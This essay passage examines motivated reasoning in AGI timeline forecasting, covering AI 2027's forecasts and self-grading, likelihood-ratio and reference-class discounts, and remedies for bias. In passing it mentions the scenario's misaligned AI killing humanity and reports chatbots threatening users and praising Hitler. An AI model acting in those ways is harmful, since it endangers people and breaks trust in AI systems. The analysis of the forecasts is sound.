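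Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally convincing essay for the other side. But other participants in the debate raised plenty of points that such an essay could have used. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, had reason to keep expectations low. Prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were telling the public that human-level AI was far away. A researcher who calls AGI distant and today's AI useful can also attract funding without considering whether the work is dangerous. In support of Taylor, one participant noted that nonprofits and universities benefit from warnings too, because people who fear a technology will pay for guidance about it.

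Taylor's examples show that forecasters can benefit from predicting early dates, but not that the pressure towards early dates was stronger than the pressure towards late ones, which she needed to show. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would be a much better test than collecting more examples.

Taylor also cited a poll in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and thought people were being misled. AGI by 2029, the executives' deadline, looks far more plausible now than it did then. One participant returned to the debate six years later and admitted having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and thought the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. The executives may still have been biased, just as Greenpeace had obvious motives for its fairly accurate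 forecasts of solar power.

People can also disagree about timelines without being biased by money or status. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. Someone who thinks new technologies usually spread slowly will interpret the same benchmark scores differently from someone who expects sudden breaks. But a person's hopes may influence which view of history she finds convincing.

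### How small biases could add up

Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* explains in more detail how such a bias might work. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving into alignment in 2022, argues that people learn to avoid unpleasant thoughts, including the thought that they may have to admit a mistake and rebuild their other beliefs. A researcher can do this while sincerely trying to find the truth.

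He thinks the motives in AI safety could push forecasts in either direction. People may want a bright future, or they may be attached to a theory, a group, or an image of themselves as willing to face doom.

Laboratory studies usually find that bias has a modest effect at each step of reasoning. People rate an argument roughly 8% to 16% higher when it supports what they favour. When they choose what to read, the odds of picking something that agrees with them are nearly twice the odds of picking something that doesn't. Some studies find that people remember arguments they agree with about 10% better, but others find no difference or the reverse.

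Expertise doesn't seem to protect alignment researchers from motivated reasoning. In a 2006 study of political arguments by Taber and Lodge, the participants with the strongest beliefs and most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. They spent most of the extra time attacking those arguments, although Taber and Lodge had told everyone to be objective.

Herd's main claim is that these effects compound. People select evidence, evaluate it, remember it, frame the problem and decide which experts to trust, and a bias at each step can feed into the next. If each of these five steps gives favoured evidence 10% too much weight, that evidence ends up with about 1.6 times (1.1⁵) the weight it should have. Someone who should put an outcome at 50% would then put it at 62%.

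This calculation assumes that the biases all push the same way and that nobody corrects them in between, but critics often challenge researchers who publish their reasoning. The studies Herd cites mostly tested students and online volunteers, often on politics, so they make bias among alignment researchers plausible but don't measure it. Herd acknowledges that some of the effect may not be bias, because someone with good reasons for a belief should be more sceptical of evidence against it.

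### Selection, deference and pressure

AI Impacts' comparison of forecasts suggests that people who expect AGI early are more likely to work on it, but it covered AGI researchers, not alignment researchers specifically. The AI Digest survey came closer to covering alignment researchers, since most of its respondents expected AGI soon and feared it. But the survey was not independent of the community it measured. Epoch AI wrote the analysis of the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in their announcement of AI 2027 that Lifland had co-founded AI Digest.

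The best-documented changes of view are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects their past medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
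| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figures are rough. Kokotajlo had given a 30% chance by 2040, which Lifland later read as a median of perhaps 2070.

Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. His new colleagues may have influenced him, but he could also see unreleased models, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. His median had already fallen further, from about 2050 to 2030, during 2020, before he worked for an AI company.

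His median forecast moved later after he left OpenAI, as desirability bias would lead us to expect when someone leaves a field. But he kept the 2027 date for more than six months before changing it, and he attributed the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. By then his reputation depended partly on short timelines, so the change was against his interest.

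Lifland's history is a clearer example of social influence. He thinks his median forecast for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Three years earlier, when his median was 2060, he had adjusted in the opposite direction because he generally assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for having them. If AGI arrives around 2030, his 2060 forecast will have been decades too late, partly because of that adjustment.

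Members of the community also share sources and often defer to one another, which sometimes makes their forecasts later. In 2026 Kokotajlo used a slower rate of progress than his own evidence suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expect AI to automate research soon. When Redwood Research published its case against Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, it thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion.

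Forecasters who share sources provide less evidence than their numbers suggest. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. The true correlation among alignment researchers could be higher or lower.

Alignment researchers' forecast dates tend to move together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that many experts' timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again within months. Such swings could come from experts copying one another or from sensible responses to the same news, since coding agents improved sharply around the end of 2025.

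The evidence of pressure to hold short timelines is anecdotal. A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* says that he and a few others publicly state long timelines, and wishes that someone more prominent would do so while still warning of extinction. This suggests that few prominent people publicly do both, which could be because others feel unable to speak or because few hold both views. But Redwood Research gave Anthropic's early date only about a 6% chance, so a safety organisation could openly reject a very short timeline.

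### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the community's best-known forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do all of the company's programming, and by the end of that year the research has led to superintelligence. In one ending, companies race ahead and a misaligned AI kills humanity. In the other, they slow down and keep control.

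The title *AI 2027* was more dramatic than the forecast. In April 2025 its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was later. Astral Codex Ten called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), for example, Lifland gave fully automated coding a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070.

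Choosing the most likely year may have been a sincere way to tell a concrete story, but it also made the forecast easier to promote. In early 2026 several newspapers compared the scenario's date of 2027 with the authors' new median estimates and reported a large delay. The authors objected that they had never been confident about 2027, though they admitted they had not displayed their earlier medians prominently.

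The AI Futures Project also graded its own predictions. The results below come from its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, and its August update.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
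| Top American company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese models' lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China combines its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against major criminal hackers, mid-2026 | Yes | No |

In February the authors estimated that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%. At a 70% pace, something they expected to take seven months took ten. By the formula used for Simon's chess forecast, that is an overrun of 43%, and a 90% pace is an overrun of 11%. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they chose to measure it.

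The two grades are not directly comparable. The August grade left out several older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses. The February grade also depended on how the authors combined the results. Averaging the 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. They explained these choices, but an outside grader might have chosen differently.

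Even if every prediction in AI 2027 had been correct so far, that would cover only the easier part of the scenario. The first two years mostly extrapolate existing trends, while the claims that made it famous concern what happens after AI automates AI research.

### Back to 2027

In 2025 the authors moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Lifland's median forecast for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after the team corrected its model and METR found that AI had slowed programmers down. By April 2026 both he and Kokotajlo had moved their dates about 18 months earlier, largely because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

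In August they added a simple way to forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it. If U is how many times faster programmers work with AI, the method assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((U at Automated Coder − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a final one of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means May 2028. If he had taken Anthropic employees' reported speed-up of 4 at face value and kept his other estimates, he would have got about 13 months, or September 2027. Any wishful thinking in the employees' reports can therefore bias a forecast by someone who has no stake in their company.

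Kokotajlo found it striking that forecasts based on programming speed, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do gave similar dates. But he had supplied the estimates for all of them, and they all used the same underlying model. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views, and said they had tried to choose them before looking at the results. Lifland had seen the simple method's results before settling his estimates for the fuller version.

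In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, about five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

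METR's estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They knew the model could be wrong, so suppose they gave the speed-up a 10% chance overall. To become 80% confident, they would have to think METR's finding was 36 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. METR was also very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Other calculations in the same post relied less on the 1.7 figure, and one based on employees' reports gave a date of mid-2028.

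The AI 2027 team used its new forecast dates to argue for an urgent pause in developing the most advanced AI. Anyone who wants a pause has a reason to say that danger is close. But the team had published later dates throughout 2025, even though its most famous work had 2027 in the title, and a group concerned only with persuasion would probably have kept to one forecast.

### Other forecasts that were too early or too late

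Around 2001, the Singularity Institute expected to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Measured against the nine years from 2001 to 2010, the overrun already exceeds 170%. The institute was forecasting its own project, so the planning fallacy may explain its excessive optimism just as well as transhumanist hope does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, forecast in 2024 that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He later started an investment fund focused on AI, which gave him a financial stake in being believed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leaves his main forecast open but counts him wrong in predicting that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because openly available Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

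Many of the community's other wrong forecasts since 2020 predicted progress too late. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast in 2020 based on how much computing power AI would need. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's finding that her model assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times. Lifland admitted in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests.

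Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another error, made in 2026, about software tasks whose results are easy to check. A researcher had expected AI to handle such tasks when they were about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the true figure was around 20 times.

People often cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as a success. It described chatbots and the growth of AI year by year, and Scott Alexander called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was helping to launch Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he had a reason to be generous. But the 2021 forecast was published with a date, so anyone can compare it with what happened.

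### Why forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score

Someone can predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Nobody would be left to record that a forecast of human extinction came true, so people can only see such a forecast fail. Even if someone correctly gives extinction a 20% chance, everyone who later checks will find that it didn't happen.

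The years before a possible catastrophe also provide little evidence about whose forecast is right. Suppose a pessimist gives AI a 90% chance of causing one within 20 years, an optimist gives it 10%, and both spread the risk evenly. The pessimist then puts the chance of getting through any one year safely at 89%, and the optimist puts it at 99.5%. If someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right, after one safe year they should still give the pessimist a 47% chance of being right. In practice, most pessimists expect the danger to come after AI surpasses people, so a safe year before then barely counts against them.

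Forecasts of warning signs are easier to score. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more unprompted incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users in 2023. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a possible counterexample, since users had prompted only some of it. If it counts, they predicted too little misbehaviour. A researcher who wanted only to alarm people would have been more likely to predict too much, though one incident is slight evidence either way.

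The authors' dates have also become harder to score, because since August 2026 the authors have forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow AI down and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the authors can fairly say that the condition wasn't met, as the IEA did about its solar scenarios. If the pause they want happens, we may never learn whether their dates or warnings were right.

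## How to discount an interested forecast, including one's own

A discount is the correction a listener applies to a forecast because of the forecaster's interest in it. The simplest discount adds a fixed number of years to every enthusiast's date, but this would have made the solar forecasts and many recent AI forecasts less accurate. A better method is to estimate how much more likely the speaker is to say "soon" if the technology is near than if it is not.

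### The likelihood ratio

To discount an interested forecast, a listener can compare how often the speaker says "soon" when the technology is coming soon with how often the speaker says it when it isn't. Statisticians call the ratio of these two rates the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem the listener multiplies her odds by it. Suppose she gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 0.25. An enthusiast who says "soon" 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is false has a ratio of 1.5, so his forecast raises her odds to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. A more careful speaker who says "soon" 90% of the time when it is true and only 15% of the time when it is false has a ratio of 6, so the same forecast raises the listener's probability to 60%.

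The two speakers are equally good at recognising a technology that is near. The enthusiast's forecasts are less informative only because he raises more false alarms.

| Speaker | Says "soon" when it is near | Says "soon" when it is not | Listener's probability after "soon" | After "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Careful speaker | 90% | 15% | 60% | 3% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
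| Promoter who always says "soon" | 100% | 100% | 20% | – |

An enthusiast's bad news deserves more weight than his good news, because he tends to predict success even when it isn't coming. Suppose he says "soon" 90% of the time when a technology is near and 60% of the time when it isn't. Hearing "soon" should then multiply a listener's odds that it is near by 1.5, while hearing "not soon" should divide them by four. By the same reasoning, Musk's admission that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 deserved more weight than his forecast that Grok 5 would overtake it.

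If a listener thinks a technology has a 20% chance of arriving soon, hearing "soon" from a promoter who would say it either way should leave that estimate at 20%. The promoter's motive is a reason to ignore the statement, but not to go below 20%. The listener should go lower only if they think the promoter is more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true, as a company might be if it announces launch dates mainly when it is short of money.

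The false-alarm rate is usually the hardest number to estimate, because few people have made enough forecasts to measure it. A listener can try a range of rates instead. If the enthusiast's rate is between 40% and 80%, hearing him say "soon" would bring her estimate to between 36% and 22%. Hearing it from three enthusiasts who reached their views independently would bring her to 46%, but if all three took their view from the same essay, she would stay at 27%.

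### Correcting dates by past slippage

Many forecasters give a date instead of a probability. If they have forecast earlier projects, a listener can divide the time each project took by the time the forecaster allowed, then multiply the new forecast by the median ratio. Suppose an engineer allowed 6, 10 and 12 months for three projects that took 9, 24 and 18. The ratios are 1.5, 2.4 and 1.5, so the median is 1.5. Her new forecast of two years becomes three years, or nearly five if the project overruns by as much as her worst one. Todd's rule for AI company leaders, which turns six months into six to 18 months, is a correction of this kind.

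The listener should also count unfinished projects. If the engineer promised a fourth project in one year and has already spent two years on it, its ratio is at least 2, and leaving it out makes her record look better than it is.

Forecasters who keep postponing their predictions can also hide their record. *Optimism Shifting* (Cassella, Dim and Karimli, 2024) studied a website where people post stock forecasts and choose how far ahead to look. After bad news, optimists tended to move their optimism to a later date, and their forecasts later did badly. Tim Draper similarly postponed his $250,000 target for Bitcoin. A listener should count each abandoned date as a miss, even if the forecaster now mentions only the latest one.

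Stretching corrects the average error but can't show which forecasts are bad. Chen and colleagues tried this kind of correction on Manifold's markets about personal goals, where prices were too high. A correction learned from earlier markets improved forecasts in later ones by only 1.5%. The main problem was that prices did not distinguish well between the goals people would achieve and those they wouldn't.

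### Reference classes and the Treasury's uplifts

A forecaster with no track record can use the record of similar projects instead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in 1979, and it is now called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, works out how far each one overran, and places the new project in that distribution. At first she ignores the details of her own plan, because such details make people think their project will be the exception.

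Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives percentages, called uplifts, for officials to add to their estimates.

| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
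| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |

The upper figures are not worst cases. They are the average past overruns for conventionally procured projects at the stage of an outline business case, and officials start from them. They may then reduce the uplift as they deal with the causes of past overruns:

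corrected duration = planned duration × (1 + uplift × (1 − share of the causes dealt with))

In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital has a planned duration of 28 months and an uplift of 39%, which gives about 39 months. If the planners choose an experienced contractor, survey the site and take other precautions that together remove 24% of the usual causes of delay, the figure falls to about 36 months. Somebody independent should check that they have taken these precautions.

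HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for judging spending proposals, tells public bodies to measure their own past forecast errors first and use the table's generic figures only if they lack the data to do so. Those figures come from a 2002 review of 50 projects, so some of the averages must rest on very few cases.

### Do uplifts make forecasts better?

The best evidence that uplifts work comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021), which looked at 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003. Their costs exceeded the estimates by 5% on average, compared with 38% in the 2002 review. The paper also compared them with 68 American projects that did not use uplifts. British officials set budgets that they expected half of their projects to meet, and 62% did. American officials aimed for 70%, but only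 53% stayed within budget.

The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. The 2002 review covered many types of public project, whereas 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) put the average overrun for British roads at 20% before any allowance for risk. Park also had to leave out projects the government cancelled, which may have included some of the worst.

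Individual projects remained very hard to predict. One of the 39 cost 176% more than its estimate and another cost 58% less. The transport department also applied the method only to costs, so the results don't show how well it works for dates. Anyone who applies a duration uplift to a technology forecast is relying more on the principle than on a test of it.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, with important exceptions. Road planners in Iceland had little to gain because their estimates were already fairly accurate. For 57 dams that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some good projects as well as bad ones, with no overall economic gain. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* also criticises the method as inaccurate, on the evidence of a single large project, the Signalling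 Programme.

Cantarelli and colleagues also describe a simulation in which a forecast that combined the reference class with a model of the specific project beat either one alone. This fits the likelihood-ratio method, in which the reference class supplies the starting probability and the details of the case then adjust it.

Choosing the reference class can matter more than applying the uplift. Oxford Global Projects has schedule data on 1,318 software projects, mostly from outside Britain. In that group, a project planned to take one year had an even chance of finishing on time and a one-in-five chance of taking more than 19 months. Based on the 36 British projects alone, it had an even chance of taking more than about 18 months and a one-in-five chance of taking more than about 29. Either group is a reasonable choice for forecasting a British software project. The British projects are more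 similar to it, but the estimates are less reliable because there are so few of them. Oxford Global Projects suggests that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough, though it supplies such data and has an interest in people using it.

### Ways a discount can go wrong

No finished project closely resembles building AGI, so people borrow discounts from other fields. Suppose someone says AGI is five years away. The Treasury's uplift for software and "leading edge projects" would lengthen that to just under eight years, and Simon's overrun on chess to 20. The IEA's 2010 error about solar power would shorten it to 18 months, and the AI researchers' error about famous mathematical problems to four months. A listener who picks a comparison after hearing the forecast can justify almost any date, so she should choose it beforehand and explain why it fits.

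It is also easy to subtract the same bias twice. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how to avoid this with an invented £100 million project and an uplift of £66 million. The planners find a risk that would have cost £30 million and spend £10 million preventing it. Because the uplift had already allowed for risks of that kind, they cut it by £30 million to £36 million. The total, including the £10 million spent on prevention, becomes £146 million.

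Double counting usually starts when a listener corrects a forecast for the speaker's track record and then again for her motives. If an engineer's projects take 1.5 times as long as she says, that figure already includes the effects of her hopes, the planning fallacy and any exaggeration for her employer. Adding another year because she owns shares would count those effects again. She may also have corrected the forecast herself. If her first guess was 32 months and she stretched it to four years before telling anyone, a listener who multiplies by 1.5 again will expect six years. The listener can avoid this by asking whether she has already adjusted her estimate.

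Motive is very weak evidence of whether an argument is sound. A company's computer-checked proof is just as valid if the company published it to raise its share price. Motive matters more for judging what the speaker has left out. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, each with a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck. The chance that at least one will look impressive is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the company publishes only an impressive one, the result can be accurate and still mislead. Asking how many tests the company ran is therefore more useful than asking whether it wanted a good result.

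People may also imagine a motive that the forecaster doesn't have. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, ran three experiments on what listeners infer from a forecast. In the first, 296 Dutch students read about a legal expert who predicted the result of a coming referendum on a surveillance law. On a nine-point scale, students rated his own support for the law at 5.8 when he expected it to survive and 3.6 when he expected voters to reject it. They also thought he was more right-wing when he expected it to survive, although he had said nothing about his own opinions.

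In the second experiment, 198 Americans read 28 forecasts by different people on subjects from the weather to a cure for cancer. As in the first experiment, forecasters who expected an event seemed to want it more, by an average of 0.9 points. The effect was strongest for events that some people want and others don't, such as an election result. The arrival of advanced AI is such an event, so someone who forecasts it for 2029 can easily sound as if she is looking forward to it.

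These listeners had some reason to infer a wish from a forecast. Their own hopes and expectations were correlated, at 0.29 on average, and they inferred a wish most readily for the events where that correlation was highest. But a listener who infers a wish from an early date, and then discounts the date because of that wish, is discounting it merely for being early. Evidence of a motive has to come from somewhere else, such as the forecaster's job, shareholdings or earlier statements.

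SPSP's *Our predictions about future events affect people's impressions*, a summary from a society of social psychologists, describes the third experiment, which involved a loyal party supporter called Jack. Participants doubted Jack's loyalty when he was pessimistic about his party's chances. An alignment researcher who forecasts a long timeline may likewise seem less committed to the cause, and one at an AI company who forecasts a high risk of disaster may seem disloyal to the company.

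### When the speaker expects a discount

Forecasters can respond to a discount by exaggerating more. Park cites a warning that planners may become more optimistic once they know officials will adjust their figures. Kahneman thought reference classes could correct deliberate misrepresentation as well as honest optimism, provided an independent body checked the forecasts. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into British transport planning, expected it to do little where deception was the main problem. Park's results support Kahneman's view, though we can't tell from them how many of the original errors were deliberate.

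Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested values, and some of them earned more if the volunteers guessed high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were less accurate.

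The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt freer to do so once everyone had been warned. Either could happen when a researcher begins a talk by mentioning her shares in an AI company. Disclosure works better if people can still avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. So an organisation that requires disclosure may get better forecasts mainly because some of its staff sell their shares.

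### The bias blind spot

Correcting one's own forecasts is harder than correcting other people's because people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. Stanford students in their study rated themselves less prone to eight common biases than the average American. In another of their experiments, many students rated themselves better than their peers on various qualities. After reading that people tend to inflate such ratings, most of these students still insisted that theirs were accurate or too modest.

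Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of thinking ability had a slightly larger blind spot, meaning a tendency to think others are more biased than they are. People with smaller blind spots were no less biased on the reasoning problems themselves. So when a researcher says "I know I'm biased towards short timelines", she shows some modesty, but her admission is no particular reason to think her forecast is better.

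People probably miss their own biases because they look for them by introspection, and wishful thinking feels like ordinary thinking. Relying on a written procedure or on other people should therefore work better than trying to be objective.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking for a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction is the easiest remedy, and it has good experimental support. In a basketball experiment, Park and colleagues found that desire affected probabilities much less than yes-or-no predictions. They also cite studies in which people told to follow their hunches made more optimistic forecasts than people told to assess the evidence, so when making one's own forecast it is better to judge by the evidence than by instinct.

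The closest evidence is mildly against writing down what one wants before forecasting. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, asked 708 baseball fans about a game involving their favourite team. Some fans said which team they wanted to win before predicting the result, and others predicted first. Some had also just worked on a puzzle designed to make them care about having consistent beliefs. Compared with fans who hadn't done the puzzle, those who had were more biased if they stated their preference first and less biased if they predicted first.

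The order of the questions may matter less for people who haven't just been made to think about consistency. But alignment researchers care a good deal about consistency, so it seems safer to write the forecast before the wish. Recording the wish still lets the researcher check years later whether her errors leaned towards what she wanted.

Considering the opposite has worked well in some experiments and failed in others. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it in 1984 on supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read two studies with conflicting results. People usually rate the study that agrees with them as better designed. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study as highly if its results had gone the other way.

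Listing reasons a forecast could be wrong has been less useful for predicting how long work will take. In 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to imagine ways a task could go badly, but this hardly changed their predictions because they found the bad scenarios implausible. Long lists can also backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual result was inevitable. Apparently they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few, so two or three good reasons are probably enough.

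Public scoring can reveal a bias but does not reliably remove it, as the football fans in *Hope Over Experience* showed. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a judgment helps most when people don't know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed to a view. People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it. A researcher whose readers all have short timelines may therefore benefit little from publishing her reasoning to them, and more from sending it to someone whose views she doesn't know.

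Scores also take a long time to accumulate. Someone who forecasts only the arrival of AGI will get one result in a lifetime, so she also needs to forecast questions that will be settled within months.

Bets discourage people from stating forecasts they don't believe. Like the accuracy bonuses in Mayraz's and Engelmann's experiments, though, they may do little to change sincere beliefs. Many people also dislike betting against what they want. Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick offered college sports fans a free $5 bet that would pay if their own team lost. More than 45% turned it down, and the researchers concluded that accepting would have felt disloyal. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that a person doubts her own forecast.

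Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so one solution is to pay them first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of extinction. But he said he took the bet partly because Caplan had a remarkable record of winning bets and he hoped to put that record on the side of survival, so the terms are rather weak evidence of what he believed.

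Forecasting before discussion keeps people from copying each other. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 that when students could see one another's estimates of facts such as crime figures, their answers became more alike without becoming more accurate on the whole. Discussion can help afterward. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires answer general-knowledge questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. The benefit could be smaller for timelines, because those questions had known answers and nobody had much reason to care what they were.

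In structured disagreement, opponents agree in advance on what would change their minds. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration when the opponents design and run a study together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried it with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The participants spent about two months reading, debating and looking for questions that would settle their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%.

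The project mostly failed to produce agreement. The two sides came to understand each other's arguments but found few events before 2030 that they expected to bring them much closer. This suggests that their disagreement was mostly not about the next few years of progress. Misunderstanding is also a less likely explanation for the disagreement, though both groups could still have been defending what they wanted to believe.

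### Correcting a colleague's timeline and then one's own

Suppose an alignment researcher has a colleague who works at an AI company and owns shares in it. In December 2026, the colleague tells him there is a 70% chance of an Automated Coder, AI that could replace all of a company's programmers, by the end of 2028. He wants to know how much to change his own forecast in response.

Before the conversation, he should already have written down his own forecast and his reasons for it. Say it was 30%, or odds of 0.43. He then checks that they are forecasting the same thing. If she is thinking of an AI that writes most code while people supervise it, they may not disagree.

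Next he looks at her record. Suppose she has answered 20 questions about AI progress that now have results, and she gave at least a 70% chance to eight of the ten events that happened and four of the ten that did not. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, which would raise his odds to 0.86 and his probability to 46%. Twenty questions is a small sample. If she had given at least 70% to five of the events that did not happen, instead of four, his probability would be 41%. With three, it would be 53%.

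He makes no further deduction for her shares, because her record already reflects any effect they have on her forecasts. He would need to reconsider if she had acquired them after making most of those forecasts. He also asks where her 70% comes from. If it rests partly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which he has read too, he has already counted some of her evidence, so he might reduce the ratio to 1.4, which gives 38%. If she has seen an unreleased model, he should reduce it less, and ask what the model failed to do as well as what it did.

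His own 30% needs the same treatment. Suppose he has given 12 earlier events about a 30% chance and six of them happened. He has been too cautious, but 12 cases are not enough to replace his 30% with 50%. A simple compromise treats his judgment as worth a fixed number of past cases, here 20:

corrected forecast = (20 × 0.3 + 6) / (20 + 12) = 0.375

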